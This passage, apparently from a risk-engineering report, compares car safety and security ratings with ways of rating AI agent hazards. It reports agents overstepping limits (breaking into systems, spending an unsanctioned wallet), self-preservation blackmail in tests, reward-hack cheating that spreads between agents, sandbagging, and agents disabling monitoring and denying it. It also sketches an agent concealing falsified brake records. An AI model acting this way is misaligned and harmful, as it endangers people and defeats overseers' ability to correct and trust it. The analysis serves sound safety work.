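This would be a clear improvement, but it depends on someone finding a specific weakness or incident. Breier and Hou's method likewise reopens a decision when the design or the expected attackers change, when a new secret or check is added to the system, or when someone publishes an attack on a similar component. A more capable AI model may trigger none of these, even if it makes many attacks easier at once, and an attacker who uses one privately doesn't need to publish the attack.

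Faster attackers affect the no-credit rule less because it already assumes an attacker who needs at most a week. However, the rule covers only attacks on chips, and it stops applying once the supplier has provided evidence that an attack takes months. A manufacturer could sort its other ratings by the factor that contributes most to each. Low ratings that depend on months of expert work need checking after each large advance in AI, while those that depend on physical access to the car need checking less often.

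## Does a misaligned AI behave like a fault or like an attacker?

Engineers rate faults by exposure and attacks by feasibility because an attacker, unlike a fault, chooses when to act. Harmful behaviour from an AI system can resemble either. The system may make an error unrelated to whether anyone is supervising it. It may work around an obstacle to finish its task, without hostile intent. Or it may act strategically and behave differently depending on whether it expects to be watched.

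### Errors

In July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Its job was to think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one of the pages had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions ruled out purchases, logins and anything destructive, but not form submissions.

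The model faced no obstacle, and its mistake doesn't seem to have depended on whether anyone was watching. An analyst could treat the mistake much like a malfunction in a car. Suppose one page in 1,000 has a sensitive form and the model wrongly submits one such form in ten. Since the pages are random, the analyst can multiply the two figures and expect one bad submission per 10,000 pages.

Developers can measure some harmful behaviour in ordinary use. Anthropic examined about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and found that roughly 1 in 1,300, or about 1,150 conversations, had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. That is enough for a stable estimate, so the rate should be similar the following week if the model and its users stay much the same.

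The figure may not carry over to a new model or a new kind of use. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only when models are exposed to the full range of real-world use. Exposure classes for cars have the same limitation, since an estimate of how often drivers encounter black ice in Florida would not apply in Manitoba.

### Workarounds

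The police tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In the others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Some cases involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

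By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents involving its own agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one agent downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website that had initially refused its request. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical, but the model went ahead anyway. It described the money in the wallet as "effectively abandoned".

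We can't estimate a frequency from the 19 cases, because OpenAI discovered many of them months late and nobody knows how many it missed. By 26 September it had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

Like attackers, these agents look for another route when one is closed, though how persistently they do so varies. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network, but someone had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic replayed parts of three of the incidents with a filter that blocks dangerous actions. After a block, Claude Mythos 5 often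 tried similar actions again with only simple changes, while Claude Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target. The replays were few, but they suggest that some models switch paths as a human attacker would and others mostly don't.

In other ways, the models behaved more like faulty equipment. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to hide evidence. Prevention can therefore include measures that wouldn't deter a human attacker. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to confirm that every task is solvable and to tell the model explicitly what is off limits, since agents with an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it.

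Anthropic also built two simulations to measure how often its models misbehave in such conditions. In one, the model could solve a cybersecurity task only by going outside the permitted scope. In the other, it could finish an ordinary computing task only by probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it worked in.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the cybersecurity task | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
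|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two columns rank the models differently. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the sandbox boundary, yet it took a severely harmful action in a third of the cybersecurity runs. Sonnet 4.6 was the worst model in one simulation and about average in the other. An analyst therefore can't use a single number for a model's propensity to attempt harmful actions.

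Rates from real systems differ even more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested it with internet access. But when Anthropic searched 481 million of its own transcripts, it found only the four known incidents, which comprised seven runs, or about one in 69 million. The figures are compatible because few of those transcripts would have combined open internet access with a task that invited an attack.

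Anthropic doesn't know how often an impossible task or unclear permission comes up in ordinary use, and this frequency is essentially exposure. The model doesn't choose when it meets an obstacle, so asking how often the dangerous situation occurs still makes sense for workarounds. The rate of misconduct within that situation predicts future behaviour only for the same model in similar circumstances.

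Training can change the rate too. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that automated graders probably rewarded OpenAI's agents for undetected cheating, which makes such cheating more likely next time. Anthropic tested a similar idea by deliberately training a model on 80 flawed tasks that it could pass by cheating. In a simplified simulation of an attack on another company, this model attacked in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models did.

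### When one agent's cheating changes the others

The rate can also change from one hour to the next, with no new training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it. The study had 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid registered each experiment's design and predictions in advance.

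Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, which marked each entry as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. At these rates, if half of a large team sees an accepted cheat, about 49% of the team will cheat, seven times the rate for agents working alone.

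Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected cheats in the record still cheated. A single sentence in the instructions also made a difference. Among agents who saw no teammate's work, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when that sentence was left out.

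Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and set up one agent in each network to cheat. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the team experiments, because Vaid controlled only the first cheater and not which neighbours cheated later. The problem the agents are given also seems to matter a great deal, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on a second problem.

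The results may not apply to every model or to real incidents. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents in one real incident probably found the message board of shared exploits only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents who found it may have been easier to influence than average.

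Still, the study shows that developers can carefully measure a rate of misconduct and then find a very different rate after a minor change in the surroundings. Engineers can usually add up random faults across a fleet because a worn-out chip in one car doesn't make the chips in nearby cars fail. They can't add up misconduct this way across AI agents that read each other's work, because one agent's behavior can influence another's.

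### Strategic behaviour

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe the treacherous turn, an extreme form of strategic behaviour in which a system appears aligned during training, then reveals different priorities once it is in use and capable enough. Grey and Segerie count an output as deceptive only if it doesn't match what the model's internal representations suggest, so behaviour that merely surprises people doesn't qualify.

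Most of the evidence comes from simulations and experimental models. In 2025, Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where they read internal emails indicating that they might be replaced. According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of test scenarios, and models from other companies behaved similarly.

The scenarios were artificial, though, and Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real deployments when it published the study. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company has since traced the blackmail to internet texts that portray AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Anthropic considers the problem solved in newer models. If that is right, the 96% applied only to one generation of models in one set of scenarios and was useless for predicting how later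 models would behave.

Another Anthropic study, from November 2025, examined an experimental model trained on real coding tasks. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model hid its aims 70% of the time and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either. The model that Anthropic trained on 80 flawed tasks in 2026 also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring in simulations. Both studies show that training which rewards cheating can lead to covert behaviour, but not how common such behaviour is in released models, which go through training meant to prevent it.

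In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. It presented them as concrete examples that could help developers measure such failures, so they do not include rates for these failures.

It can be hard to tell whether an AI is acting strategically or just working around an obstacle. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring while working on tasks. One of the agents then denied it. Weakening the monitoring could have been just a way to finish a task, but the denial looks more like concealment.

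Anthropic changed its view of the Claude break-ins. In July 2026 it considered them closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased. When it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the preceding context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Mythos 5 was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This could be a sign of strategic behaviour, but the model's answers were inconsistent, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight during the incidents.

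### Why tests can mislead in either direction

A frequency measured in tests predicts behaviour in use only if the model behaves the same way in both. In the 2025 blackmail study, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. The pattern was nearly the opposite in Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity simulation, where the model had expressed a belief that the situation was in some way fake in every run with a severely harmful action.

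An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests as tests. It misbehaves in 1% of those and in 20% of the tests it takes to be real. The measured rate is:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%

If the model takes every situation in real use to be real, it misbehaves 20% of the time there. Now suppose the model is careless when it thinks nothing is at stake, and misbehaves in 40% of the tests it recognises but only 2% of the others. The measured rate is then 32.4%, and the rate in use is 2%. More tests of the same kind won't help, because the model behaves differently in tests than in use, and a larger sample only measures the test rate more precisely.

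Analysts can vary the evidence that a model is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. This is better than counting only the runs in which the model gives no sign of having noticed the test, because models don't always write down everything that affects their behaviour, and what they do write can be wrong. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

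The model's reasoning can also distort the count. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the break-in, because the model had written that it believed it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### Assume an attempt, or estimate its probability?

Security engineers assume that someone will attempt every worthwhile attack. Applying the same assumption to AI would mean treating a model as if it will try any harmful action it can, and asking only whether it could succeed. Some safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, rely on the model being unable to succeed.

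Navaie (2026) gives reasons for such caution in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Aviation engineers can set numerical targets for catastrophic failures because they have records of past failures, well-defined failure modes and fairly stable conditions. AI alignment has none of these, and a model that passes a test may have deceived the testers. Navaie therefore wants researchers to treat every safety claim as false until it survives severe tests. The blogger thezvi argues that the absence of hostile intent should not reassure us, because a model that gets around restrictions to finish its task already shows the classic alignment failure.

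Anthropic instead estimates propensity, meaning how likely a model is to attempt sabotage. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 bases the estimate on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and the results of alignment tests, and argues that the model could not have undermined those tests. Anthropic rated the risk low but not negligible, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

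If a rating assumes that the AI will attempt a harmful action, better behaviour does not change the rating. Attempts to cross the sandbox boundary fell from 59% of runs with Mythos 5 to none with Mythos 5.1, but such a rating would be the same for both. Developers would have to pay for the same safeguards either way, and might keep a well-behaved model from doing useful work. As models become more capable, more harmful actions also become feasible, so more hazards get the top rating and the ratings become less useful for setting priorities.

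Estimating the probability is cheaper if the estimate is right, but justifying a low estimate takes a lot of evidence. If a model makes no harmful attempt in 10,000 independent test runs, the usual 95% confidence bound still allows a rate of up to about 0.03%, which could mean 300 attempts over a million uses. The bound holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

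The reason for assuming an attempt also differs between cars and AI. For a mass-produced car, the assumption is reasonable because so many different people could try an easy attack. Copies of an AI model don't act independently like this, because they share the same weights, the numbers set by training. If each run independently had a 1% chance of an attempt, at least one attempt in a million runs would be practically certain. If there is instead a 1% chance that the model would sabotage its developer whenever it saw a good opportunity, the chance of sabotage stays at 1% however many copies run, but if it happens, many copies may do it at once.

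Analysts could estimate rates for errors and workarounds and assume an attempt only for strategic behaviour. But they would first have to tell which kind of behaviour they are dealing with, and Anthropic's change of mind about its own models shows how uncertain that can be. Where a wrong classification could lead to a catastrophe, assuming an attempt is safer. For lesser harms, a measured rate is more useful if analysts repeat the measurement when the model, its tasks or the agents around it change.

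## What happens when the same AI hazard is rated both ways?

Suppose a company that maintains trains uses an AI agent to schedule inspections, order parts and, in some tasks, update the inspection records for brakes. Depot staff rely on these records to decide which trains may run. If the agent changes an entry from "worn" to "passed", a train with bad brakes may go back into service and people may die. The company and all the scores for this hazard are invented. ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 cover road vehicles, so using their scales here is only an analogy.

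### Exposure and controllability

A safety engineer would rate severity S3, because people may die. Exposure becomes the share of the agent's tasks in which it can edit brake records. If that is 4,000 of its 100,000 tasks a year, or 4%, the class is E3. Controllability becomes the chance that staff notice a false entry and reverse it before the train leaves. If they do this 95% of the time, the class is C2. The three class numbers add up to 8, which gives ASIL B.

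This works well for honest mistakes. Suppose the agent makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 tasks, at the same rate for every kind of task. That is 100 errors a year, four of them in tasks where the agent has access to the brake records. Staff miss 5% of those, so the company can expect one false brake record to get through every five years.

The 95% needs measuring, though, even if the agent has no bad intentions. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 language models long series of editing tasks on real documents, including accounting ledgers. Every edit had an exact inverse. For example, a model would split a ledger by type of expense and then merge it again, so a perfect model would have ended up with the original document. After 20 edits, three of the strongest models of early 2026 had corrupted 25% of the content on average.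 Newer models may do better. The errors were sparse but severe, and Laban and colleagues note that people who delegate such work may lack the time or expertise to check it. Short trials don't predict the damage well. Two models that scored 91.5 and 91.1 out of 100 after two edits scored 48.3 and 64.1 after 20.

Both classes become unreliable if the agent chooses when to act and hides the change. If it saves its 100 harmful changes for tasks with access to the brake records, all 100 affect those records instead of four. Staff who still catch 95% would then miss five a year. Cutting the agent's access doesn't help much, because a suitable task comes up about every two hours if 4% of tasks have access, and every three or four days if only 0.1% do. Even a copy with no memory of earlier tasks can do this by acting whenever its current task allows it.

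The controllability rating fails because the 95% catch rate comes from ordinary mistakes, which often look odd, as when a brake pad appears thicker than it was a month ago. An agent that deliberately falsifies an entry can choose a plausible thickness and cancel the matching order for spare parts. If staff catch only 20% of these changes, 80 of the 100 get through.

*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) shows how well such concealment can work, using a simulated car whose lane-keeping system received a falsified position signal. The attacker recorded normal data from the car's network, fitted a statistical model to it, and then sent values close to the model's predictions, plus a small error that built up gradually. The car ended up 1.25 metres from its correct position and out of its lane, while the reported position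 looked normal. Seven monitors, each set to a false-alarm rate of 1%, flagged at most 2.4% of the readings during the attack. For four cruder attacks, the best monitor flagged between 66% and 100%.

A cautious analyst who knows nothing about the agent's timing or skill at concealment would have to assume E4 and C3. That assumption raises the hazard from ASIL B to ASIL D, and it would give every other life-threatening hazard from the agent an ASIL D.

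### Feasibility for an outsider and for the agent

A security engineer would ask how much effort it takes to falsify the record. The table gives scores for an outsider, for the agent in its present job, and for the agent after the company withdraws the agent's access to the brake records and withholds the details of the records system.

| Factor | Outsider | Agent in its present job | Agent without access or details |
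|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist expertise | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the item | 7 | 0 | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Equipment | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 0 | 21 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High | Low |
| Risk value for a severe impact | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The outsider has to break into the company's network, which takes an expert up to a month with specialised tools. They also need confidential information about how an entry releases a train, and up to a month of undetected access. The total is 25, just enough for a feasibility rating of very low.

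The agent needs none of this. It can make the change within a minute, it knows how the records work because it maintains them, and the company has given it an account and the software. If the company took away the account and the documentation, the agent would have to get access another way, for instance with an employee's password, and work out which entries matter.

Scoring the agent only by what it still lacks departs from ISO/SAE 21434, which counts everything an attack path requires, even if the attacker already has it. The standard's method could still cover the agent by rating a separate path that starts from the agent's own account. That path might take less than a day and require a proficient person, confidential information, unlimited access and standard equipment, which adds up to 10 points and is still high feasibility. The two methods can give different ratings for harder tasks.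 If falsifying the record took several kinds of expert and strictly confidential information, the path would score 19 under the standard and rate medium, but an agent that already had both would still score 0 under the other method and rate high.

There is a good reason for the standard's approach. Gregory Wyss of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, describes difficulty as a property of the target that indicates how capable an attacker must be. In *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, Wyss (2022) argues that difficulty changes more slowly and predictably than the likelihood of an attack. Scores for what an agent lacks can change as soon as the company installs a new model, even if the records system stays the same. If the company writes down what the path requires and, next to it, what the agent already has, it needs to recheck only the agent's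 entries when it installs a new model.

### Hard no longer means unlikely

For cars, a very low feasibility rating is reassuring partly because few people could carry out the attack. Henniger and colleagues relied on this when they converted the effort an attack requires into a probability.

This inference fails for a capable AI model that runs in many copies. Suppose 20,000 copies of the same model work for companies that maintain trains, aircraft and lifts. Either all of the copies have the skill to make a difficult change or none do. If there is a 5% chance that the model has the skill, the expected number of capable copies is 1,000, but the actual number is either 0 or 20,000. A new version of the model could change the number from one to the other in a day. The difficulty of the change is still evidence about whether the model can make it, but not evidence that only a few copies can.

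Unlike human insiders, the copies also don't tire, so they can keep up an attack for a long time or across many conversations with different employees, as Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) note in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*. They expect companies' large-scale use of AI systems to strain existing protections. They also count carrying out a plan across separate copies as a skill that evaluators could test for.

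The old reasoning still holds only for access, which doesn't come with the model. The train company can give three copies access to the brake records and refuse it to the rest. The other copies may be just as skilled, but they would first have to find a way into those records.

### When almost everything rates high

The company might also rate other things the agent could do, such as deleting the inspection calendar, paying a false invoice or sending passengers the wrong timetable. If the agent has the skill, information, tools and access for all of these, each scores 0 and gets a high feasibility rating. On the standard's example matrix, the risk value then depends only on impact, so the company could have ranked the hazards by impact without rating feasibility.

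More capable models make this saturation worse, because they bring the points for time and expertise down to zero. If the agent's ordinary software is also all the equipment it needs, only knowledge and the window of opportunity can add points. These are all the possible totals:

| Access | Knowledge: public or already known (0) | Restricted (3) | Confidential (7) | Strictly confidential (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
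| Unlimited (0) | 0, high | 3, high | 7, high | 11, high |
| Easy (1) | 1, high | 4, high | 8, high | 12, high |
| Moderate (4) | 4, high | 7, high | 11, high | 15, medium |
| Difficult (10) | 10, high | 13, high | 17, medium | 21, low |

Thirteen of the sixteen combinations rate high and none rates very low, so the risk value for a severe impact cannot fall below 3. If the company makes access to the brake records difficult but the agent remembers how they work, the total is 10 and the rating stays high. The point scale suits human attackers, who usually need time and skill as well as access. A company that wanted to use it for agents would have to move the boundaries between the ratings. It could also bring back EVITA's infinite score for a target the attacker cannot reach.

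The factors that still distinguish hazards are the ones the operator controls, which are access, information and part of the equipment. For example, the company could require every change to a brake record to be signed with a physical device that the inspector carries. If that device counts as specialised equipment, it raises the total from 21 points to 25, and feasibility drops to very low.

Withholding information is the least reliable of these measures. ud din and Ahmed compared their attacker, who used recordings, with one who had the car's confidential design data. Both pushed the car equally far out of its lane and were about equally hard to detect. The attack that used design data scored 21 points, which is rated low feasibility, while the one that used recordings scored 8, which is rated high. Seven of the 13 points between them come from the knowledge required, and the rest come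 from the recording attack needing less time and expertise.

The train company's agent might do something similar. If it can still read old brake records, it may work out which entries release a train. If it does, its knowledge score falls from 11 to 0, its total falls from 21 to 10, and its feasibility rating returns to high. For chips, Breier and Hou sensibly rate the necessary information as public unless there is evidence that the attacker needs controlled information and can't recover it from a spare unit. For the agent, the company could give testers everything the agent can read and award points for secrecy only if they fail to work out the rest.

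### Objections to rating the agent as an attacker

The agent may be able to do more than it shows, because a model can deliberately do badly in a test, which evaluators call sandbagging. For tests of whether a model can manipulate people, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest a threshold such as 99% confidence that it succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Reaching that confidence takes about 4,600 attempts without a success, and those attempts don't show that the model is incapable if it failed on purpose.

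Evaluators can look for sandbagging by varying the signs that they are watching, or by adding random noise to the model's weights. A model that lacks an ability should get gradually worse as the noise increases, whereas one that is hiding the ability often gets better at first. Dassanayake and colleagues caution that none of these checks can yet give complete assurance.

Scoring the agent's time and expertise at 0 avoids this problem. The analyst has then already assumed the agent is able, so hidden ability can't make the rating too low. These scores also make the ratings saturate, but that is probably acceptable for severe hazards, because Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, expect safety arguments based on a lack of ability to weaken fastest as models improve.

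Another objection is that feasibility leaves out intent. The agent in its present job gets a risk value of 5 whether it would falsify a brake record at the first opportunity or never. The same gap appears when *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a safety case for a company called RobotCorp with official British guidance on human insiders, which lists capability, opportunity and motivation as the preconditions for malicious behaviour. The safety case barely covers motivation. It assumes that the AI is misaligned and relies on monitoring, controls and resilience to deal with whatever the AI does. This approach suits train brakes better than false invoices, where the safeguards may cost the company more than the fraud would.

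Feasibility also gives no credit for detecting or reversing the change. ud din and Ahmed found the same problem in cars. Their concealed attack and the four cruder ones all got the maximum risk value of 5, although the monitors missed only the concealed one. They therefore add a factor for evasion to one of the standard's example formulas:

R = 1 + I × F × E

I and F are numerical values for impact and feasibility, and E is the share of falsified readings that the best monitor fails to flag. The concealed attack's risk value stays at 4.91. The value drops to 1.83 for an attack that replays old readings and to 1.01 for one that sends random values.

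This separates the attacks, but it goes too far. The random values threw the simulated car almost 25 metres off course, and an alarm doesn't prevent that unless someone or something intervenes in time. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) describes an OpenAI case in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Such a response would come too late if a train left the depot an hour after the false entry. Rein considers current AI systems relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour from human reviewers, but warns that logs help only if the agent can't tamper with them.

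An older method from Sandia, described in *Risk-Based Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Wyss, 2011), scores an attack on 13 aspects of difficulty, one of which is stealth. Each level is worth three times as many points as the one below it, from 1 to 81. The 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City gets 1 point for stealth and 21 in total. A theft of personal data with malicious emails gets 9 for stealth and 43 in total, and sabotage at a high-security site gets 27 for stealth and 157 in total. On such a scale, better monitoring of the brake records would raise the agent's difficulty score because the agent would have to work harder to stay unnoticed. A quick way to restore the correct records would not raise it, because it helps only after the attack has succeeded.

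The last objection is that the attacker and the rated system are the same. A car maker protects its product from people outside the company and cannot control how they think. The train company bought the agent, relies on it and can replace it, and the developer can retrain it, but none of this affects a rating of effort. The agent may also help produce the evidence for its own rating if it writes the logs or the documentation for the records system. Delaney and colleagues advise developers deciding what to publish about their safeguards to consider that a misbehaving AI might read it.

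The company can answer part of this objection by treating the records system as the thing to protect and the agent as one of its users, like an employee with an account. That works as long as the agent has no part in protecting the records. If the agent also runs the backups, approves changes or maintains the monitoring software, it isn't really separate from the system, and the company has to move those jobs elsewhere before the rating is very useful.

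### Feasibility, response and propensity

A hybrid rating could deal with most of these problems by keeping three judgements apart. Each needs its own evidence.

| Part | What the train company has to find out | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | What the agent still lacks to falsify a brake record | A complete list of permissions, and attempts by testers who have the agent's accounts, tools and information |
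| Response | How often staff find and reverse a concealed change before the train leaves | Unannounced drills with convincing false entries, and logs and backups that the agent cannot alter |
| Propensity | How likely the agent is to try | Tests with tempting opportunities, records of past incidents, and studies of the model's internal workings |

The response rating reintroduces controllability with a stricter test. Drills with ordinary typing errors would give the same misleading 95%, so the company could instead ask testers, or another copy of the model, to make the false entries as convincing as possible. The company also has to avoid counting a safeguard twice, following Breier and Hou's rule that each consideration should enter a rating only once. Requiring a second person to approve a change before it takes effect makes the attack harder, so it counts under feasibility, while comparing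 the entries with the inspector's original notes afterwards counts under response.

To combine the two, the company could lower the risk value by one if staff reverse at least 90% of concealed changes in time, and by two if they reverse at least 99%. Similarly, in ISO 26262, each step down in controllability class usually lowers the ASIL by one level. The agent in its present job has a risk value of 5. Suppose the company stores the inspectors' notes where the agent can't reach them and compares them with the records before each departure. If drills show that this catches 99% of false entries, the risk value drops to 3. This is the same value the company would get by withdrawing the agent's access and withholding the details, but the agent can keep doing its job.

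The size of these steps is arbitrary. With the evasion formula, 90% detection would lower the value from 5 to 1.4, close to the minimum. That seems too large a reduction for a deadly hazard when the undetected 10% could put several trains with bad brakes on the line.

Propensity is the hardest part to support with evidence. Delaney and colleagues recommend experiments that give a model what looks like an unmonitored chance to act against its developer. They also recommend reporting every incident of worrying behaviour, however minor, and counting serious misconduct by other developers' models as evidence. *AM-Bench* (2026) contains such tests for agents in different industries, using scenarios that combine a threat and an opportunity the agent could exploit. In a scenario for the train company, the agent might be told that it will lose its job if too many trains are out of service, and be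 able to edit the brake records.

Dassanayake and colleagues consider current methods for showing that a model is trustworthy largely insufficient, partly because the model may recognise that it is being tested. If an agent has behaved well in real use for a year under close monitoring, that record can't justify removing the monitoring, because the monitoring may be why it behaved well.

Turning propensity into a probability and multiplying it by the chance of success and the damage can misstate the risk, because these terms depend on one another. Wyss objects to such equations for this reason, as Cox did in the dispute over terrorism risk. For example, if the agent falsifies brake records only on shifts when nobody checks them, multiplying the averages understates the risk.

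The company should therefore record propensity separately and not let a low estimate reduce the rating of a deadly hazard. For lesser harms, such as false invoices, the estimate can help decide which safeguards to pay for first. Wyss also thinks the probability of an attack is useful in the short term, when new intelligence points to a particular target. For example, if another company catches the same model falsifying records, the train company has good reason to suspend its own agent's access that day, before anyone revises the rating.

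## What do AI risk assessments rate at present?

The largest AI developers mostly rate what a model can do. They name a dangerous ability, test new models for it, and add safeguards when a model has the ability or comes close. A model's rating does not improve if opportunities for harm are rare, so the practice is more like rating attack feasibility than rating exposure.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

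OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the improvement of AI itself. According to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could create unprecedented new ones. Some abilities that would be especially useful to a misaligned AI, such as sandbagging and undermining safeguards, have no thresholds yet. OpenAI lists them as research topics because of limited understanding or inadequate tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

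In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), analysts trace the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then define a "critical capability level" as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to follow those paths. The April 2026 edition adds "tracked capability levels" for less severe harm, including one for stealth and situational awareness.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) directly concerns misaligned AI. A system crosses it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is moderately capable of subterfuge and of pursuing goals on its own. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

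| Developer | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High capability | Safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI | Critical capability | Safeguards already during development |
| Google | Critical capability level | Security for the model's weights, safeguards in use, and a safety case |
| Google | Tracked capability level | Similar measures, in proportion to the smaller harm |
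| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Public reports on the model's abilities and propensities, the monitoring and the overall risk |

The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical capability. At the High level, only the cybersecurity threshold appears to require safeguards against misalignment, and only when OpenAI uses the model widely in-house.

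Anthropic used to tie each capability level to a set of required safeguards and promised to pause development if it could not put them in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. Since February 2026, it has instead recommended that developers make a strong argument for safety because, it says, nobody can yet specify in advance which tests and safeguards will be right. It also no longer promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies may set the pace of development.

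Some of these thresholds closely resemble the expertise factor in the points method for cars. One of Anthropic's thresholds applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as science undergraduates, to make known chemical or biological weapons. Another applies to models that could replace the leading specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. In both cases, the model reduces the expertise the attacker has to supply. On the ISO/SAE 21434 scale, an attack that needs a proficient person instead of an expert scores 3 points lower.

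A capability threshold still differs from a feasibility rating. Car makers score what an attack path requires and leave out the attacker's resources, whereas AI developers fix the requirement in advance and measure the attacker, which is the model itself or a person using it. Locking a car's debug port makes the attack less feasible, but when Google adds monitoring, the model is as capable as before, and the improvement counts only in a separate assessment of the remaining risk.

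That assessment can also consider propensity. When a model reaches the tracked level for misalignment, Google can accept the risk if it thinks the model is very unlikely to have propensities that would lead to significant harm. Google's process therefore includes versions of all three judgements from the hybrid rating for the train company's agent, although it starts with ability.

Starting there is practical because a developer can test an ability before anyone has caused a disaster with it, but the tests may be inconclusive. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal tests and from expert assessments. Assuming that an ability is present until someone rules it out is much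 like Breier and Hou's rule of giving a chip no credit without evidence.

### Arguing that a model is unable to cause harm

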